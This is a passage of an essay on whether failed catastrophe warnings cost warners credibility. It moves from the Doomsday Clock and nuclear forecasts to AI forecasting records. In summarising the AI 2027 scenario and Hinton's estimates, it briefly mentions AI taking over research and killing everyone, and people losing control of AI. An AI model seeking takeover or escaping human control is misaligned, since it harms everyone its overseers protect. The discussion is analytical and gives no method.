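| 1953 | 2 minutes | Hydrogen bombs |
| 1963 | 12 minutes | Test ban |
| 1984 | 3 minutes | Breakdown of arms talks |
| 1991 | 17 minutes | End of the Cold War |
| 2007 | 5 minutes | Climate change added to the dangers |
| 2020 | 100 seconds | Nuclear and climate dangers |
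| 2026 | 85 seconds | Arms race, climate, biology, artificial intelligence |

By the Clock's 75th year, the *Bulletin* had moved it back eight times and forward sixteen, according to The Walrus' *The Doomsday Clock*. It has moved the Clock forward three more times since. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) attributes the latest setting to wars involving nuclear powers, the end of New START, weak climate policy, the possible creation of "mirror" bacteria, and the military use of artificial intelligence.

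In answers to common questions, reposted by Middle East Transparent, the *Bulletin*'s staff say the Clock is "not a forecasting tool" and that they study past events and existing trends. This isn't quite consistent with the 2026 statement, in which the experts recall warning that any delay "increased the probability of catastrophe". A claim that the probability has gone up is a forecast, even without a number. Nobody can compute a Brier score for the Clock, because the *Bulletin* has never published what probability, over what period, 85 seconds to midnight represents.

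Critics object to the Clock's scale. New Statesman (2023) compares it to a scale of 1 to 100 on which the reading never drops below 99. That comparison assumes the Clock covers a whole day, but Langsdorf drew only the last 15 minutes before midnight, so a setting of 17 minutes is past the safe end of her drawing. A better objection is that a move from 89 seconds to 85 suggests a precision that nobody has.

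The Clock also performed poorly at the most dangerous moment of the Cold War, the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. It stood at seven minutes to midnight, where it had been since 1960, and the next change was to twelve. The *Bulletin* usually replies that the Clock reflects lasting trends and the crisis was over in two weeks. That is reasonable, but it means the Clock gives little warning of the kind of crisis most likely to start a war.

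Some critics repeat the objection Davis made in 1946. *Threat Level Midnight Forever*, an article in The Dispatch, says physicists and biologists can be trusted on science but not on whether Vladimir Putin will use a nuclear weapon. This objection is weaker than it was against Urey, because the board that sets the Clock now includes specialists in arms control and diplomacy. Lawrence Krauss, a physicist who used to chair the *Bulletin*'s board of sponsors, wants the magazine to concentrate on accurate information about science and technology, according to The Spectator.

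Others think the warnings have lost their effect. PJ Media's *The Doomsday Clock and the Politics of Manufactured Panic* (2026) compares the Clock to a smoke alarm so close to the oven that people take out the batteries. PJ Media is a conservative site, and its opinion may owe as much to the *Bulletin*'s criticism of President Trump as to any false alarm. But in 404 Media's *The Doomsday Clock Ticks Closer to Midnight. Does Anyone Care?* (2026), a writer with very different politics no longer felt any need for the Clock's reminder, because the news was frightening enough.

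Even hostile writers often give the original scientists some credit. The Federalist's *Retire The Doomsday Clock* (2016) accepts that they were right to remind people during the Cold War how close destruction was. Salon's *The Doomsday Clock is an imperfect metaphor* (2023) defends the present Clock on much the same ground, arguing that the danger is just as real despite the Clock's faults as a measure.

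The *Bulletin* itself is doing well. More than half of its website's visitors come from outside the United States, and half are under 35. In June 2026 a South Korean university system announced a peace prize for the magazine's 80 years of work (Pope, 2026, *The Bulletin to be awarded the Miwon Peace Prize*). The next month Nobel laureates and religious leaders met at the Vatican to call for limits on nuclear weapons and artificial intelligence, and the magazine covered the event in *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin, 2026). The *Bulletin* has kept the respect of people like these through 80 years of unfulfilled warnings, though many of them already agreed with it.

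### Mueller, Pinker and the Kuwait oil fires

John Mueller has drawn on the failed forecasts more persistently than anyone else. In *Atomic Obsession* (2010) he collects decades of confident predictions of nuclear war, rapid proliferation and nuclear terrorism, and argues that people who repeat them today deserve little trust. Among others, he criticizes the political scientist Graham Allison, who in 2004 thought a nuclear terrorist attack on America within ten years was more likely than not. Mueller also thinks that false alarms lead to deaths. Fear of an Iraqi bomb helped to justify sanctions and then a war, which he believes killed more people than the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki combined.

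Steven Pinker, a psychologist, makes a similar case in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He quotes the old predictions, including Snow's, and points out that the Clock was closer to midnight in 2007 than in the year of the Cuban missile crisis. Like Lilienthal in 1950, he worries that people who constantly hear that the world is doomed will give up on improving it. He doesn't conclude that nuclear weapons are safe, and he supports reducing their numbers. Some of his admirers go further. The American Council on Science and Health's *Doomsday Watchers Gleeful that It's Two Minutes to Apocalypse* cites him to argue that deterrence works and nuclear war isn't very likely.

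The failed forecasts are good evidence against claims that catastrophe is certain within a decade, but much weaker evidence against an estimate of 1 percent a year. A list of the failures also leaves out what the same scientists got right, such as the Soviet bomb, the lack of a defense against nuclear weapons, and fallout.

Optimists have made forecasts too. Mueller argued in 1989 that major war between developed countries was becoming obsolete, and Pinker later popularized the idea of a "long peace". In 2018 the computer scientist Aaron Clauset calculated that the peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years before statisticians could distinguish it from a lucky run. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 started the largest war in Europe since 1945. The invasion has made Mueller's forecast look less likely to hold, but it doesn't refute it, because the great powers have still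 not fought each other directly.

The Kuwait oil fires gave critics of scientific warnings another favorite example. In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues argued that smoke from cities burning after a nuclear war could block sunlight and cause a "nuclear winter". In January 1991, when Iraq was threatening to burn Kuwait's oil wells, Sagan warned on television that the smoke might rise high enough to disrupt farming across much of Asia. He compared the possible effect to that of the 1815 eruption of Tambora, which caused a year without a summer. Fred Singer, an atmospheric physicist, replied on the same program that rain would wash the smoke out within days.

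Iraqi troops lit more than 600 wells. The smoke darkened the sky at noon and lowered temperatures around the Persian Gulf by several degrees. But most of it stayed below about six kilometers, too low to last long or travel around the world, and it did not harm Asia's harvests. Sagan had been wrong about how high the smoke would rise, the most important step in his forecast. Others had used similar science and got it right. In March 1991, while the wells were still burning, Richard Small published an analysis in *Nature* that found no serious global effect.

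Researchers who still think a nuclear war would cause a nuclear winter reply that burning oil wells are a poor model of a burning city, because hundreds of separate fires don't produce the single huge column of hot air that can carry smoke upward from a firestorm. In 2017 smoke from forest fires in British Columbia did reach the stratosphere. Sunlight warmed the soot and lifted it from about 12 to 23 kilometers within two months, much as the nuclear winter models had predicted. This shows that the mechanism exists, but not how much soot burning cities would produce, which is still the most disputed number in the theory.

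Critics often list Sagan's forecast with those of the atomic scientists, though he was not one of them. He discussed his mistake openly in *The Demon-Haunted World* (1995). The mistake doesn't seem to have hurt his standing much with other scientists. In 1994, three years after the fires, the National Academy of Sciences gave him its highest award for using science in the public interest.

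## Whether missed forecasts cost warners their audience, and the case of AI

Forecasters don't always lose their audience when a forecast is wrong. Sagan kept most of his standing after his forecast about the Kuwait fires failed, and the *Bulletin* has kept its readers through decades of warnings. How much trust a forecaster should lose for a missed forecast depends mainly on how sure they were.

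Suppose a listener thinks a forecaster is either reliable, so that the event really has the probability $q$ he states, or an alarmist, so that its real probability is a lower number, $r$. If the event doesn't happen, the listener should multiply the odds that the forecaster is reliable by

$$\frac{1-q}{1-r}$$

A listener might start out thinking that a forecaster is equally likely to be reliable or an alarmist. Suppose the forecaster gives an event a 95 percent chance, where an alarmist would say 95 percent about a 5 percent risk. If the deadline passes without the event, the chance that he is reliable drops from 50 to 5 percent. If he had said 10 percent, where an alarmist would say 10 percent about a 1 percent risk, it would drop only to 48 percent. Until the deadline is close, the listener has little reason to change his mind in either case.

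A listener can also trust a forecaster less and still follow his advice. If a precaution costs $C$ and prevents a loss of $L$, it is worthwhile on average whenever the chance of the loss is greater than $C/L$. Going down to the basement takes only a few minutes, so it makes sense to obey tornado warnings even if most of them are false.

### Experiments with warnings and advisers

Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, had 240 American students play 100 rounds of a game. In each round, a student either paid a fixed cost or risked losing 100 tokens. The cost was 75 tokens for half of the students and 25 for the other half. Without further information, the first group did best to take the risk and the second did best to pay. Some students saw the exact probability of a loss in each round, some saw advice to pay or take the risk, and others saw both or neither.

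| Share of sensible choices | Probability only | Advice only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| When students should depart from their usual choice, high cost | 88 percent | 62 percent | 82 percent |
| The same, low cost | 94 percent | 68 percent | 91 percent |
| When they should stick to it, high cost | 81 percent | 86 percent | 83 percent |
| The same, low cost | 78 percent | 87 percent | 83 percent |

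Warnings ask people to depart from what they usually do, and giving students a probability persuaded them to do so much more effectively than bare advice. Part of the reason was the "cry wolf" effect, the loss of trust after false alarms. In the model Bolton and Katok fitted to the students' choices, each earlier wrong forecast lowered the odds that a student would follow the next call to change course by about 5 percent for those who saw probabilities and 9 percent for those who saw only advice. In a follow-up experiment, explaining how the advice was worked out was a poor substitute for giving the probability.

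These students had an easier task than people who hear a forecast of catastrophe. When the cost was high, they saw the advice to pay only if the chance of a loss was above 75 percent, so most of the warnings came true. They also learned the result within seconds.

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, found much the same thing with a more realistic task. Participants received overnight temperature forecasts, along with advice that was sometimes a false alarm, and decided whether to salt a town's roads. Very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions, but lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference. Adding an uncertainty estimate to the forecast made people more willing to follow the advice and improved their decisions.

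Probabilities can also mislead, because people tend to underestimate how fast a small risk adds up. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a 1 percent chance of nuclear war each year. Some people average the years and conclude that the risk over a century is also 1 percent, when it is 63 percent. A warner who gives a yearly figure should therefore also give the risk over the whole period.

In an experiment that Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) reported in *Cheap talk and credibility*, confidence helped accurate advisers, but participants gave low ratings to advisers who were confident and wrong. The 184 participants, mostly students, guessed strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs and revised each guess after hearing from a fictional adviser. Some advisers claimed to be about 95 percent sure and others only about 30 percent. For the first five photographs, an adviser was either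 always right or always wrong, by 20 to 40 pounds, and participants learned the true weight each time.

In a second experiment, participants either got no information about the advisers' accuracy or had to pay for it. Confident advisers now swayed participants whether or not the advice was right. Participants were also less interested in buying the record of an adviser who sounded sure, so bad advisers were less likely to be found out if they sounded confident.

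Most forecasts of catastrophe resemble the second experiment. Nobody could check Snow's ten-year forecast in 1961, and by 1970 few people would have gone back to check it. Related experiments described by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology suggest a remedy. People start out too optimistic about their advisers, and that optimism shapes how they interpret what they see, but the bias disappeared when the researchers gave them accurate expectations about each adviser at the start.

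A recent AI event shows how much a confident warning can sway people who know too little to check it. In March 2026 Harvard hosted a talk and discussion about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book whose title states its forecast about superhuman AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares 89 attendees' answers from before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 percent. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the self-described experts raised their estimate, and 20 percent lowered it. The attendees had chosen to come, so they may not represent the wider public, and they answered immediately afterward, so the survey can't show how long the change lasted.

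### Tornadoes, volcanoes and the end of the world

About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, so they are a good test of whether false alarms badly damage trust. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter found that tornadoes kill and injure more people in places where a larger share of warnings are false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent, with other factors held equal. But Simmons and Sutter did not observe whether the victims had ignored a warning.

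For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues surveyed 804 residents of counties with recent tornado warnings, asking within a month of each event what they had done. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken any protective action. The researchers estimated that ten more false alarms per hundred warnings were associated with about 18 percent lower odds of taking such action.

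Yet the residents hardly noticed the false alarms. Nearly 65 percent rated their frequency at 1 or 2 on a scale of ten, although more than half the warnings in most areas were false, and a county's actual rate didn't predict its residents' estimates. People seem unlikely to lose trust over errors they weren't aware of, so the counties may differ in some other way that affects behavior. Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the result.

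A larger study found no such effect. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States in 2016. The false alarm rates in their counties averaged about 87 percent, and roughly 30 percent lived where every warning in five years had been false. Neither the actual false alarm rate nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. People who believed that false alarms were common were more likely to act.

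The studies also measure different things. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) linked false alarms and missed tornadoes to lower trust in the National Weather Service, and lower trust to weaker intentions to respond, but people may not act as they intend. Together, the studies suggest that false alarms do some harm, but that people can keep taking an easy precaution against a frightening danger even after many of them. A warner who asks for something much harder, such as world government, can't count on the same patience.

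People also care about whether a warning was reasonable. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, about 35 percent described a warning given without good cause, and some spoke of lies. Another large group described a sensible warning about a storm that happened to change. People who think of false alarms in the second way may forgive a missed forecast if the forecaster had good evidence.

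In 1976 the authorities evacuated more than 70,000 people from around the La Soufrière volcano on Guadeloupe, but the great eruption they feared never came. French volcanologists quarreled bitterly about the evacuation, but according to *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, people later judged it justified. Failures to warn drew lasting criticism at Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia, where about 23,000 people died in 1985, and at Ontake in Japan and Whakaari in New Zealand. The same paper argues that false alarms do the most damage when the public hears each alert as a yes-or-no prediction.

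None of this research involved a forecast that the world would end. The classic study of one is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), in which the psychologist Leon Festinger and two colleagues observed a small group that expected a flood in December 1954. When no flood came, they reported, the believers became keener to convert others. But in 2025 the historian Thomas Kelly used Festinger's papers to argue that the group had sought converts before the date, that most members soon gave up the belief, and that the researchers had interfered. If Kelly is right, even committed believers may stop believing when a dated prophecy fails.

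### How forecasters excuse a miss

An audience also hears the forecaster's explanation of why the event didn't happen. In *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, a talk about his study of 284 experts and 28,000 forecasts, Tetlock (2007) recalled excuses such as "It almost went my way" and "I'll be proved right later". He had examined such excuses in *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics*, which followed experts as their conditional forecasts came true or failed. Experts who had been wrong used the excuses more and kept most of their confidence in the theories behind their forecasts.

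Tetlock lists seven main defenses. Any of them can be true, so the table adds a question to help tell a fair use from an evasion.

| Defense | Question for the forecaster |
|---|---|
| The conditions weren't met | Did you state them beforehand? |
| An outside shock intervened | Would you excuse a rival for the same reason? |
| It almost happened | Have you also counted the times when you were almost wrong? |
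| Only the timing was off | By what date would you admit defeat? |
| Politics is too unpredictable | Why were you so confident? |
| It was the right mistake to make | What did the precaution cost? |
| Something unlikely happened | How have your other forecasts done? |

Defenders of the nuclear warnings mostly argue that the forecasts' conditions were not met, that war almost happened, or that only the timing was wrong. "It almost happened" is the most persuasive of these arguments, but Tetlock found that experts use it more readily to excuse a failed forecast than to question a successful one. He summarized the pattern in the title of a 1998 paper, "I Was Not Almost Wrong but I Was Almost Right".

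Accepting near misses can also change who looks like the better forecaster. In their study of 25-year forecasts, Tetlock and colleagues rescored the answers as if certain events had happened. The experts' lead over the generalists grew if Iran was assumed to have acquired the bomb before 2022, but disappeared if a nuclear war was assumed to have happened before then. A scorer who accepts near misses therefore has to decide which ones count before seeing who benefits.

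Experts also have a motive to see danger in their own subject, because danger makes the subject important. Tetlock and colleagues expected proliferation specialists to exaggerate the risk for this reason, though they noted that prudent experts know false alarms hurt the whole profession.

### How AI forecasts have scored

People often confuse two kinds of AI forecasts. Capability forecasts predict what AI systems will be able to do, while catastrophe forecasts predict that AI will kill or disempower most of mankind. The predicted dates have already passed for many capability forecasts but for almost no catastrophe forecasts.

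Forecasts of AI capabilities have mostly been too low. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a contest organized by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, in which forecasters predicted AI scores for June 2022 on two standard tests, MATH (competition problems) and MMLU (exam questions in many subjects). Many forecasters thought a score above 20 percent on MATH was extremely unlikely, but the best model reached 50.3 percent. Forecasters underestimated progress again the following year, and AI experts underestimated it even more.

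The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected more progress than most people, but his forecast for FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, was still far too low.

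| Forecast | Predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, by June 2022 | 12.7 percent | 50.3 percent |
| MMLU, by June 2022 | 57.1 percent | 67.5 percent |
| Todd: FrontierMath, by the end of 2026 | 32 percent | 94 percent by September 2026 |
| Superforecasters: combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, by the end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

All four errors are in the same direction. Test scores can exaggerate progress, because companies train their systems on similar problems, but that can't explain the revenue. So the people who warned that AI would advance quickly have a better record so far than those who told them not to worry.

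That record is little help in judging forecasts of catastrophe. In December 2024 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had left Google the year before to speak freely about AI's dangers, put the chance that AI would wipe out mankind within thirty years at 10 to 20 percent. Spread evenly, 20 percent is about 0.7 percent a year, so we would expect two years without extinction whether he is right or wrong. If that has not happened by 2054, his Brier score will be between 0.01 and 0.04, which is good, but a single outcome proves little.

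Fast progress supports one premise of the argument for catastrophe, that very capable AI is coming soon. It doesn't test whether people will lose control of such systems, or whether the systems would then do enough damage to end civilization. Similarly, the Soviet Union built the bomb, as Urey expected, but the war didn't follow.

### Missed dates and moved dates

Critics have already used failed forecasts against people who warn about AI. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Five years later radiologists were still in demand, and skeptics have quoted the remark ever since. In 2025 he told The New York Times that he had meant only the analysis of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. This is the timing defense Tetlock described, and it may well turn out to be correct, but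 Hinton had set the five-year deadline himself. He was also predicting a benefit, so the miss is better evidence of his sense of how fast hospitals change than of his judgment of danger.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. Six months later, critics pointed out that this hadn't happened for programmers in general. Amodei replied that it had happened inside Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with. He hadn't specified whose code he meant in the original forecast, so both sides could claim to be right.

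The most prominent dispute about a moved date concerns *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four colleagues published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over AI research during 2027, and in one of two endings it later kills everyone. By that November Kokotajlo had moved his best guess to around 2030. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, complained that people who call a forecast "AI 2027" and change the date within months should also change the name. Kokotajlo replied that the authors' estimates were already later than 2027 when they published. That was true, since his own had been 2028, but many readers had understandably taken the title for the forecast.

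The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, then moved the forecasts much earlier. All the forecasters in the update now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow its development. Before the update, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave only even odds that it would arrive before 2029. They also see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

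Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, and these forecasters publish their revisions, so their record is easier to check than that of the people who kept saying the Soviet bomb was "five years" away. But estimates that move by years in both directions within nineteen months can't be very precise. Krishnan's criticism was fair as a complaint about the title, but it held up for only about a year as evidence that the danger was remote.

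Warnings about particular AI systems have also looked like false alarms. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared that people would use it for deception. It released the full version that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse, and critics still bring up the episode when a company calls a new model dangerous. OpenAI can reply that it was right to err on the side of caution. Its defense is stronger than most warners' because it called the decision "an experiment" at the start and said it wasn't sure the decision was right.

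Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading AI warner and a coauthor of the book discussed at Harvard, argued in 1999 that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and would probably destroy mankind. In a 2022 essay, *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, the researcher Ben Garfinkel cited this failed forecast as one reason to put less trust in Yudkowsky's later estimates, though he conceded that Yudkowsky had been only about twenty. A forecast that old deserves some weight, but less than his later predictions about AI.

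### Past scientists' mistakes as evidence

People who warn about AI also cite failed forecasts, but ones in which experts underestimated how soon a technology would arrive. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord described how Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" in 1933 and Szilard thought of the chain reaction the next morning. In 1939 Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", but less than four years later he was running a reactor. Wilbur Wright thought in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, but he achieved it in two. Yudkowsky had already used the same examples to argue that AI could arrive without a clear warning.

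*Failures in technology forecasting?*, an essay by a researcher who largely agreed with their conclusions, questioned the examples. Rutherford's remark had annoyed Szilard and helped prompt his discovery, so the timing wasn't a coincidence. When somebody asked Fermi what he meant by "remote", he said ten percent, and forecasts of ten percent should come true one time in ten. The story about Wright comes from a speech he gave in 1908, after his success, and he may have made the original remark out of frustration.

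A commenter replied that the Rutherford story makes technology look even harder to predict, since Rutherford could hardly have expected his own dismissal to set off the discovery. Another argued that Fermi's ten percent doesn't excuse him, because if experts say "remote" when they mean ten percent, their audience can't tell whether something important is close. The second reply seems right, and it applies equally to atomic scientists who said "inevitable" without giving a number.

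The essay's better objection is about how examples are selected. Suppose experts have confidently stated a thousand times that some technology is far off. A writer looking for four wrong statements could choose from ten if only 1 percent were wrong, or from five hundred if half were. He would find his four either way, so they show that such errors happen but hardly anything about how often. The same applies to Mueller's and Pinker's collections of failed nuclear warnings. Steinhardt's contest avoided the problem by fixing its questions in advance.

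### How far AI resembles the bomb

Gordin himself compares predicting the Soviet bomb with predicting artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He considers the bomb the easier problem, because the Americans were watching one rival and already knew every detail of the technology. AGI forecasters have many organizations to watch and no agreed definition of what they are predicting. Companies now keep the secrets, as armies did in 1945. Gordin suggests that if the Americans did badly at the easier problem, nobody should expect much precision about AGI.

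The disputes over Amodei and *AI 2027* bear out his point about definitions. His point about secrecy applies only partly to AI. Nobody in Washington could examine a Soviet reactor, whereas millions of people use AI systems every day and anyone can test them. The best unreleased systems are hidden, but usually only for months.

From 1945 to 1949, people with more secret information tended to expect the Soviet bomb later, and they were further off. In Todd's review, however, the AI company leaders, who know the most secrets, came closer than the public did. This is probably because Groves knew everything about his own project but was forecasting the Soviet one, while the head of an AI company is largely forecasting his own company's work.

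Ord lists other differences in his study of the bomb project. When he wrote it in 2022, the world wasn't on the brink of total war, the new technologies weren't weapons, and companies rather than governments were leading their development. He therefore compared the history of the bomb to "another traveller's journey in a nearby land". Some of these differences have since become smaller, as armies have adopted AI and governments have come to see it as a national rivalry.

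AI warners also have to convince their audience of more than the atomic scientists did. By the time the atomic scientists spoke in public, the bomb had destroyed two cities, so they had to persuade people only about what would happen next, not that the bomb worked. AI warners have to persuade people that a system nobody has yet built will be both possible and dangerous. Each new capability makes it easier to believe that such a system is possible, but no event comparable to Hiroshima has shown that it would be dangerous.

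AI forecasters have one advantage in that their capability forecasts can be checked every few months. The atomic scientists had to wait for a single Soviet test, and by the time it came most of the public had stopped following their forecasts. If Sah and colleagues' results hold outside the laboratory, frequent and visible scores should make unjustified confidence more damaging to AI forecasters' credibility. But a good record on capabilities could also win them unearned trust in their forecasts of catastrophe, which nobody can yet check.

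The largest difference is commercial. The atomic scientists had interests, including their research budgets, but they didn't sell weapons. Several of the best-known people who warn about AI run companies that sell it, and forecasts that AI will be enormously powerful attract investors whether they are promises or warnings. *Below the Surface* (2026), a paper on trust in science, argues that repeated promises of imminent breakthroughs wear down trust, and that the disappointment spreads to science as a whole. If AI companies overpromise, independent researchers who warn about the same systems could lose credibility because of the companies' forecasts.

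Not every warning is a sales pitch. Warnings also invite regulation, which companies often resist, and some warners were willing to give up money to speak. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. He now runs an organization whose influence depends on people taking short timelines seriously, so he too has an interest in the matter, but a wish to sell AI can't explain his forecasts.
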